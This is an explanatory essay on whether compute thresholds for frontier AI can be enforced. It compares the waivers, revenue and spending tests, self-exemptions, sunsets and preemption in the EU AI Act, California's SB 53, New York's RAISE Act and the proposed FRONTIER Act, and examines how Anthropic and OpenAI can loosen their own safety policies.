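# Can compute thresholds for frontier AI be enforced when developers can obtain waivers or exempt themselves?

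## What is a compute threshold, and what counts as a way out of it?

A compute threshold is a stated amount of computation above which a legal rule applies to an AI model or to the company that trains it. Governments use these thresholds to separate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, from the many smaller models. A company that trains a model above a law's threshold is a frontier developer under that law.

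Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, set the first compute threshold. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), developers of these models had to notify the government, report on the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and share the results of red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own model to find its faults. A law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, calls the order the "first living example" of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 (White House, 2025). Compute thresholds remain in other laws, at 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and at 10²⁶ in US states' frontier-model laws.

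A compute threshold may fail to constrain anyone because lawmakers picked a bad number. It may also fail because a developer whose model is clearly over the threshold can get permission to ignore the rule or decide for itself that the rule does not apply.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. People easily confuse FLOP with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and by that analogy FLOP per second is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP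 in a week. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in a week would take about 530,000 of these chips running at full speed.

For most language models there is a shortcut that needs no information about chips:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the model's prediction, and about four are used to work out how to correct the model. The approximation suits "dense" models, in which every parameter is used to process every token.

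Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is more than three times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of the American one, so the model is regulated as a frontier model in the EU but not in a US state that uses 10²⁶.

Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. At the chip speed and 50% utilisation used in the Commission's worked examples, training the model above would take about 20 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or 53 days on 16,000 of them.

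Calculating a model's training compute is easier than deciding what to count. The Commission allows an error of 30% either way, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used slightly more than 10²⁵. It counts fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. It leaves out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a "parent" model whose abilities the developer then distils into a smaller one. A small model can therefore gain much of a large model's ability without the large model's training compute being added to its total. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the first and largest stage, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, which was a fair reading in 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats pre-training compute as a good example of a proxy going wrong, since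 reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, has grown in importance.

### Triggers and caps

The same compute threshold can serve as a trigger or a cap. A trigger imposes duties such as reporting or testing once a developer reaches the threshold, but training stays lawful. Under a cap, the law forbids training, or another use of compute, above the threshold without permission.

Under current frontier-model laws, crossing a compute threshold triggers obligations. A company may train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and sell it in the EU, provided that it notifies the Commission, evaluates the model, manages the risks, reports serious incidents and keeps the model secure. Caps, which would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, have so far only been proposed.

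When a developer escapes a trigger, the regulator loses information and perhaps some safety work, but when it escapes a cap, it builds the model the cap was meant to prevent. A poorly chosen threshold also undermines a cap more than a trigger. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says training thresholds are effective only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold aren't dangerous. If one of these conditions holds only roughly, a reporting rule is still worth having, but a prohibition on dangerous models works much less well.

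### Why lawmakers count compute, and why critics object

The main attraction of a compute threshold is that developers can estimate before training whether a model will cross it. They have to budget for chips in advance, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before release. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run starts that a model will cross the threshold. Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer uses, at least in principle, because a cloud company can measure a customer's usage without seeing the customer's data or code.

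Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10²⁵ training run costs about $7 million and a 10²⁶ run about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small firms. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in 2024 after California's governor had questioned the use of such thresholds, defends them largely on this ground. It argues that without a threshold to screen models first, a government worried about dangerous capabilities would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, and startups would suffer most.

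Compute is a poor measure of risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each relationship is loose, and Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can miss models that pose systemic risk and catch models that don't. ESM3, a biology model, took only 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could and should use its separate power to designate the model. Erben and colleagues think the threshold now catches too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and recommend raising it to 10²⁶.

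A fixed threshold becomes a worse measure of capability over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that rate held, a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today would require 10²⁵ in about two and a half years. Developers have also learned to make a model more capable after training by letting it compute for longer before it answers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that the EU's cutoff might miss the real source of such a model's abilities. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing regimes and found that all of them base their duties on training compute and none on inference, the computation used to run a model. It concludes that training thresholds are necessary but insufficient, which seems right.

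Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter essay, objects to compute thresholds because of developers' incentives. American law regulates banks by size, and banks generally want to grow, whereas developers want to use less compute, with or without a law, because it costs money. If regulators keep raising the threshold to follow the frontier, they will miss cheaper models that soon match frontier models, but if they leave it fixed, they will end up supervising much of the industry.

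In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) respond to similar worries by proposing to regulate large developers instead of particular models. The trigger could be a company's total yearly spending on AI research and development or on compute. Their main example is SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It had a 10²⁶ trigger, and critics pointed out that falling prices would bring more and more models under it, so its drafters added a condition that training must cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks are not tied to any one model. A company can mishandle secret algorithms, or fail to notice an insider sabotaging its safety systems, whatever the size of its latest training run.

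The spending trigger is easier to enforce than a compute threshold. A developer can shrink one training run and keep most of the resulting ability, but it will struggle to stop spending and stay at the frontier. However, a spending figure only identifies the company and doesn't show which of its models should be tested. Like a compute threshold, it would also miss a dangerous specialised model from a small firm.

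Federal policy has meanwhile tried a third measure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 selects models by their cyber capabilities, which agencies are to measure with a classified benchmark. This measure is closer to the actual danger, but it prevents a developer from calculating in advance whether its next model will be covered.

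The two camps agree more than their titles suggest. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an initial filter, with closer tests deciding what a developer must do, and the Hyperdimensional essay would tolerate reporting duties at frontier levels of compute. They disagree mostly about how much regulation should depend on such a crude measure. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should carry less burdensome and less final requirements, which makes compute a reasonable basis for triggering closer tests but a weak one for a cap with no exceptions. Any compute threshold will catch some harmless models, and the stricter the rule, the stronger the argument for exempting them. The case for ways out therefore starts from a real defect in the measure, even if developers go on to use them for other reasons.

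### Waiver, exemption and self-exemption

A waiver is an authority's decision to release a particular developer or model from a rule that covers it. Order 14110 contained an example, though not for the 10²⁶ duty itself. It told the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to make sure that their foreign resellers checked the identity of foreign customers. It also allowed the Secretary to "exempt" a cloud company from those rules with respect to a specific reseller (Federal Register, 2023). Laws use these words loosely, but this power is a waiver because an official decides about a particular case.

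An exemption is a provision in the rule that excludes a class of developers, models or activities without an official having to grant it. The EU's AI Act, for instance, exempts providers of open-source models from certain documentation duties if they meet its conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk.

In a self-exemption, the developer decides, without prior approval, that a rule does not apply to it or no longer does. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP to turn speech into text. The Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, as a sign that a model is "general-purpose" and so subject to the Act's basic duties. But they also accept that a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. The company therefore concludes that these duties do not apply to it and files nothing. It is right in this case, but it would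 have followed the same steps if it were wrong.

All three differ from concealed violation, in which a developer knows that the rule applies and hides the facts, either by reporting too low a figure or by not declaring a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the regimes it examined rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Transformer called it "vanishingly unlikely" that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and lie to the government about it. That judgement about motives may be right, but a developer with a lawful way out has little reason to lie anyway. Better detection helps against concealment but not against a generous waiver, because a developer that uses the waiver has not broken the rule.

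Of the ways out, self-exemption is the closest to evasion. A developer that honestly misreads the rule and publicly explains why it considers itself exempt has broken the rule without concealing anything. If it keeps its reasoning private, outsiders cannot easily tell an honest mistake from a pretext.

A developer that keeps a model under the threshold, through better algorithms or distillation, doesn't need a way out because the rule never covered that model. If a remedy is needed, it is to change the threshold or use a different measure.

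### Five questions to ask of any way out

A provision's label is a poor guide to how much it weakens a compute threshold. Five questions help more, and the reseller waiver in Executive Order 14110 illustrates how to apply them.

1. **Who decides?** The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence.
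2. **On what evidence?** The Secretary sets the standards. They "may include" a finding that the reseller follows good security practice, so they may also leave it out.
3. **For how long?** The clause sets no term.
4. **Does anyone publish the decision?** The clause does not require it.
5. **What happens if nobody decides?** The identity checks continue to apply, because only an act of the Secretary can lift them.

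As written, the provision gives five senior officials a role and keeps the rule in force if no one acts, but a waiver could be granted on thin evidence, last indefinitely and stay out of public view.

The speech-to-text company, by contrast, decides for itself that it is outside the rule, based on its own view of what its model can do. It has no duty to announce the decision, and it stays outside the rule as long as no authority objects. The Commission may disagree later, but it would first have to find out that the model exists.

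## What ways out do current laws and bills give developers?

Among the main laws and bills on frontier models, only the EU's AI Act lets a developer over the compute threshold apply for release from the resulting duties. In American laws and bills, the ways out mostly depend on definitions and dates. A company with too little revenue is exempt from the heavier duties without having to apply, a statute can expire, and a federal law can cancel state duties before its own take effect. Nobody makes a decision about a particular developer in these cases, so outsiders have no decision to read or challenge.

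### The EU's rebuttable presumption

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Article 52 requires the provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the consolidated text on the Commission's *Article 52* page. The two weeks can start before training ends because providers allocate the compute in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page.

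When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof. If its arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission must reject them, and the model is classified as having systemic risk.

A provider might gain time by filing a weak argument against the presumption, because Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not specify which duties apply in the meantime. The better reading is that all of them apply, since the presumption follows from the compute figure and only a successful argument displaces it. But a provider that wanted to delay an expensive evaluation could cite this gap, which one more sentence in the Act would have closed.

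If the Commission accepts a provider's argument that a model doesn't pose systemic risk, that decision has no expiry date, although the Commission may later designate the same model on its own initiative. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 doesn't require it to publish the arguments it accepts. If a model is missing from the list, the public can't tell whether the Commission accepted an argument, the model fell below the threshold, or the provider never notified the Commission.

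Providers can also request a reassessment if they have objective, detailed and new reasons, but not until six months after a designation. If the Commission refuses, they must wait another six months before asking again. This right covers only models that the Commission has designated by its own decision. The text does not give it to a provider whose rebuttal failed, because that provider's model got its status from the presumption.

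Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent infringement. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Because negligence is enough, the Commission could fine a provider that carelessly concludes that its model is under 10²⁵ FLOP, but it would first have to discover the model.

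A developer may also keep its model off the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that trains a model far above 10²⁵ FLOP and uses it only for its own research can argue that none of these duties has begun. This lets developers exempt themselves for the models that outsiders know least about.

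### Modified models and the one-third rule

Many companies further train models that other companies developed. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, as the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes this test as an indicative criterion and says it applies only to these downstream companies. If the original provider keeps training its own model, the result counts as the same model, with the same duties.

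The more compute the original model took, the more another company can use to modify it before taking on any duties. The model from the earlier worked example took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so another company could use 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it and stay under the one-third limit of 1.2 × 10²⁵. The modification alone would exceed the EU's compute threshold for an entire model.

If the modifier doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold replaces the relative one. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, this is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. If the original was trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a modifier that knows this may use up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while one that can't estimate it may use only 3.3 × 10²⁴. A modifier that wants to stay outside the rule therefore has a reason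 to produce an estimate and to make it high.

A developer that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model beyond the one-third compute threshold has to document only its own changes. For a systemic-risk model, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the developer takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification. The developer does the calculation itself and files nothing if the result is below a third.

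### California's revenue test

Under California's SB 53, a company that trains a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer and must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer's report must cover basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only "large frontier developers", which ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* defines as those with annual gross revenue over $500 million, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, although they can rewrite the framework.

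The revenue test exempts some developers without any waiver. Suppose a laboratory raises $3 billion from investors, trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has no revenue. It is a frontier developer, and its model may be as dangerous as any competitor's, but it determines from its own accounts that it is not "large" and therefore does not need a framework. The law counts revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a company whose sales rise sharply stays exempt until the next January. The established frontier companies earn far more than $500 million, so the test mostly exempts newcomers with rich backers. Lawmakers intended it to exempt small firms, but revenue alone does not distinguish them from these newcomers.

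California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that publishes no report can't be fined under it. Even the smallest "large" developer, with annual revenue of $500 million, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a single penalty is less than a day's revenue.

SB 53 also lets developers follow a federal standard in place of its own rule on reporting critical safety incidents, but this does not exempt them from reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated standard then satisfies the state's rule by meeting that standard, and breaches state law if it does not. If the Office designates nothing,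 California's own rule applies.

A less conspicuous clause gives large developers more freedom over when they report. They must send the Office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose and communicate in writing. The Office does not have to approve the schedule, so a developer that prefers to report once a year can tell the Office so and defend that schedule as reasonable if anyone objects.

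Since its amendment, New York's RAISE Act has closely followed California's SB 53, with the same compute threshold and revenue test. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It exempts accredited universities to the extent that they do academic research. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered distillation, which SB 53 does not mention. It treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Such a clause stops developers from avoiding their duties through distillation.

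### The FRONTIER Act's size tests

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees that day. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

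The bill's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the bill also covers models that a developer only uses internally. It sorts developers by two further tests, both measured over the preceding 36 months.

| Class | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
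| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework; annual outside audit; registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

The sponsors wanted to leave start-ups alone. Representative Scott Franklin, in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, praises the bill for tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments". Ball and Ramakrishnan, in their case for regulating companies instead of models, argued that spending is a better sign than revenue that a company is near the frontier, and they are right. But the bill covers only companies that meet both a spending test and a revenue test, so the laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no sales would again escape coverage,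 however much it spent.

The spending test alone also leaves a wide gap. By Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of about $70 million for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could pay for fourteen such runs before reaching $1 billion, though spending on staff and experiments would bring it to that threshold sooner. Below the threshold, it still has to report on its models, but much of the report is supposed to give the results of risk assessments done under the developer's framework, which a developer this size does not need to have.

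A drafting error may widen the gap. Both tests combine the figures of a company and its "affiliates", so that a company can't avoid them by splitting its business in two. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines an affiliate as a person who controls, or shares control with, another "directly or indirectly", but every part of the FRONTIER Act's definition requires control through an intermediary. Read literally, the Act's definition excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, so a group could put its sales in one company and its model training in another. A court might well reject this reading, but until one does, a developer could rely on it in good faith.

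Developers apply these tests to themselves. The Commerce Department would publish a list of the large developers that have registered, so outsiders could see that a company was missing, but they could not see a private company's accounts. Failing to register costs $10,000 a day. Breaches of the reporting and framework duties cost up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so a month without a framework could cost about $30 million. On paper, these penalties are far harsher than SB 53's.

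### Officials' powers under the FRONTIER Act

The bill has no general waiver clause, but Commerce officials would still have several ways to release developers from its requirements, including by taking no action. Senator Ted Cruz's separate SANDBOX Act would rely mainly on waivers.

The simplest way out is for the government to raise the thresholds. An Under Secretary of Commerce may raise the compute threshold and the revenue and spending tests by regulation, but may not lower them, and must consider raising them at least every two years. The ban on lowering them fits poorly with the bill's criteria, which call for thresholds that include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. If better algorithms make a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP dangerous, the Under Secretary could not bring it under the law. The process is fairly open, though, because a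 higher threshold requires public rulemaking and takes effect at least 180 days after publication.

Very large developers also don't have to hire a licensed verifier if the Under Secretary never licenses one. Their one-year deadline starts only when the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier with capacity to take on the work. The Under Secretary must write the licensing rules within 180 days, but no clause sets a deadline for licensing a verifier.

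The bill itself also doesn't require a developer to carry out the corrections a verifier recommends. The developer must describe how it has responded, or will respond, to each one, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

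The federal bill contains one true waiver, and it is small. Large developers must report every three months on catastrophic risks from internal use, unless the Under Secretary agrees to another reasonable schedule. The bill does not require anyone to publish that agreement. California lets developers set the schedule without an official's consent.

The emergency powers are the closest the bill comes to a cap. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The five questions from the previous section give clear answers here:

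1. **Who decides?** The Secretary, after consulting the Under Secretary.
2. **On what evidence?** A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination.
3. **For how long?** A provisional order lasts at most 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding.
4. **Does anyone publish the decision?** The Secretary publishes final orders, renewals and decisions to lift them, with redactions. Congress receives provisional orders within three days.
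5. **What happens if nobody decides?** The order lapses and the developer may go on.

A developer can apply to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the order stays in force until it expires. Violating an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation can lead to up to ten years in prison.

The Secretary cannot use even this power against a model below the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, unless the model descends from one already named in an order. Orders cover later models trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs, so a developer could not get around an order by distillation.

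### Sunsets and preemption

A sunset is a date on which a law, or part of it, expires unless the legislature renews it. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which had a broad sunset. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft's transparency and audit duties applied to companies with revenue over $500 million and would have ended after three years, along with a freeze on state AI laws.

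A sunset clause releases every developer from the rule on the same day, without an application or a finding, whereas a waiver requires someone to act before a developer is exempt. Supporters must win a new vote to extend the rule, so opponents can let it lapse by blocking that vote. A developer can also postpone a risky release until after the duties end.

The draft's freeze was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could cover three state laws on frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter from 203 state legislators in 42 states, who warned that the technology industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own bill used the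 10²⁶ threshold and died in the state senate after the White House opposed it. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reported that Fiefia was still objecting in December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The FRONTIER Act as filed sets no such time limit on its federal duties or its preemption of state law. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws. Most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act falls within the three areas, and the bar would also apply to Illinois's SB 315 where it regulates them. The word "new" leaves some room to argue that existing laws would survive.

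If they don't, the preemption would free more developers from obligations than any other provision in the bill, for two reasons. First, Section 9 would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and the government would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. A company now subject to SB 53 could therefore go up to a year with no duty to maintain a framework under either law.

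The other reason lasts longer. The federal duties apply only above 10²⁶ operations, and the heavier ones only to large companies, but section 9 stops states from regulating AI developers of any size. A developer that falls below the federal tests would therefore have no comparable duties under state law either. Today, changing one law leaves the others in force, but if the Under Secretary raised a threshold, that one regulation could free a whole class of developers from both federal and state duties.

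Trahan has since moved to change this. Broadband Breakfast reports that the proposal described in her November 19 section-by-section summary would let more protective state laws stand. States could then cover the developers that the federal tests miss, which would solve most of the problem.

### The Senate's duty of care

Senate negotiators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, chose a different approach. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a "duty of care" that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Secretary of Commerce could request proof and send government auditors to test products. The negotiators also discussed preempting state laws on certain risks and creating a power to block the release of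 unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in federal court.

A duty of care can give developers a way out without an exemption clause, because it requires only what is "reasonable". Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable. Each developer would decide this first, and its decision would stand until the Secretary asked for proof. If the Secretary never asked, nobody outside the company would learn how it had decided. But a company couldn't escape the duty by training a smaller model or earning less, as it can with a fixed threshold. How much the duty would constrain developers depends partly on how often the Secretary would ask for proof. It also depends on whether the government would have to go to court to stop a release or the company would have to go to court to get one allowed, which the negotiators had not settled.

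The talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). President Trump had by then suggested that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes their plans for AI as still unclear. Cruz told reporters that he hoped both parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*), but for now regulation of developers in the United States is left to the states.

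### The ways out compared

| Way out | Who decides? | On what evidence? | For how long? | Published? | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: rebuttal of systemic risk | Commission | Provider's substantiated arguments | No term | Only the list of systemic-risk models | Text silent; duties probably apply |
| EU: modification under one third | Modifier | Its own compute estimate | No term | No | Modifier stays outside |
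| SB 53: revenue under $500 million | Developer | Its own accounts | One year at a time | No | Heavier duties don't apply |
| SB 53: federal incident standard | State office designates; developer opts in | Standard at least substantially equivalent | Until either withdraws | Designation only | State rule applies |
| RAISE Act: universities | Legislature | Accreditation and academic research | No term | In the statute | University stays outside |
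| FRONTIER Act: size tests | Developer | Revenue and spending over 36 months | Reassessed monthly | Only the list of registered developers | Heavier duties don't apply |
| FRONTIER Act: higher thresholds | Under Secretary | Risk, efficiency and cost | No term; no power to reverse | Yes | Old thresholds remain |
| FRONTIER Act: end of an emergency order | Secretary of Commerce | Risk no longer imminent, or order's criteria met | Until a new order | Yes, if the Secretary lifts it | Order lapses |
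| June 2026 draft: sunset | Congress, in advance | None | Permanent unless renewed | In the statute | All duties end |
| Senate talks: duty of care | Developer, then the Secretary | "Reasonable" steps, undefined | Unsettled | Unsettled | Developer's judgement stands |

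## Can developers suspend limits they set for themselves?

Frontier developers also publish their own safety policies, which contain limits that no current law imposes, such as a promise to stop training a model that the company can't make safe. Most of these limits depend on what a model can do, not on its training compute. A company can lift a limit it set for itself, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have put in writing when they might do so. California law requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, but lets the developer rewrite it. Apart from that law, a company that abandons its own limit risks little except its reputation, though several costly pauses in 2026 show that companies sometimes hold back anyway.

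### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Semafor wrote that under the old system, Anthropic would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe.

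Anthropic dropped that pledge on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies on a roadmap of safety goals and on risk reports. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which cites the news site Axios, the company now promises to delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has "a significant lead".

If Anthropic has a model it considers too dangerous, it has promised to wait if it believes its rivals are a year behind, but probably not if it believes they are a month behind. The clause as quoted gives no figure for a significant lead, and only Anthropic's own belief counts. The promise lapses when the race is close, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

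*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives two of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy. The first is that if Anthropic slowed down and others didn't, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". The second is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

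Atlas Daily replies to the first reason that "all bets are off" once rivals catch up. If every developer reasons as Anthropic does, none stops. The second reason is a better diagnosis, because a strict rule does little to constrain a company that decides whether the rule applies. But Anthropic could have kept the pledge and let an outside assessor make that decision. The new wording has a similar fault, because it gives a company that wants to continue a reason to underrate its lead.

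Anthropic didn't need a waiver to drop the pledge because it had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. It had also abandoned a smaller promise this way. In 2023 it committed to defining its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without defining ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4, but these lacked the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised. The main version history didn't mention the change, though a marked-up PDF linked from the same page showed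 it.

The policy has kept changing since February. In April, Anthropic issued version 3.1 after readers pointed out unclear wording, and described the edits as minor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, still has the appendix on competitors.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards they require. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It set itself four conditions: it would confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

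OpenAI's clause is better than Anthropic's, mainly because OpenAI has to announce when it uses it. The condition about overall risk, which looks like the strictest of the four, is easiest to meet in the situation the clause is for. Once a rival's dangerous system is on the market, a second one adds less danger than the first did. The last condition only requires OpenAI to be more careful than the rival, so the least careful developer at the frontier sets the minimum standard.

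Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) treats the clause as competitive pressure written into a company's own rules. While a developer holds back, its rivals can win customers, investors and researchers, so no developer wants to slow down first. The criticism is fair, but deleting the clause would not help much, because OpenAI could still rewrite the framework and would then have no conditions to meet.

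### What California's law adds

SB 53 makes some of these limits enforceable, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large frontier developer that breaks its own published framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The statute doesn't require advance notice or an official's approval, and it sets no standard for the justification.

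Suppose a framework forbids the release of any model that could help someone build a biological weapon until outside experts have tested its safeguards. A developer that releases such a model untested breaks the law. It would arguably comply if it instead deleted the requirement the day before the release and published the new framework four weeks later, citing competition as the reason. A developer whose framework included a clause like OpenAI's would also be following its framework if it used the clause as written.

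SB 53 at least makes quiet revisions harder. If Anthropic's ASL-4 promise had been part of a framework under the law, the company would have had to publish its reasons for any material change within a month of making it. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

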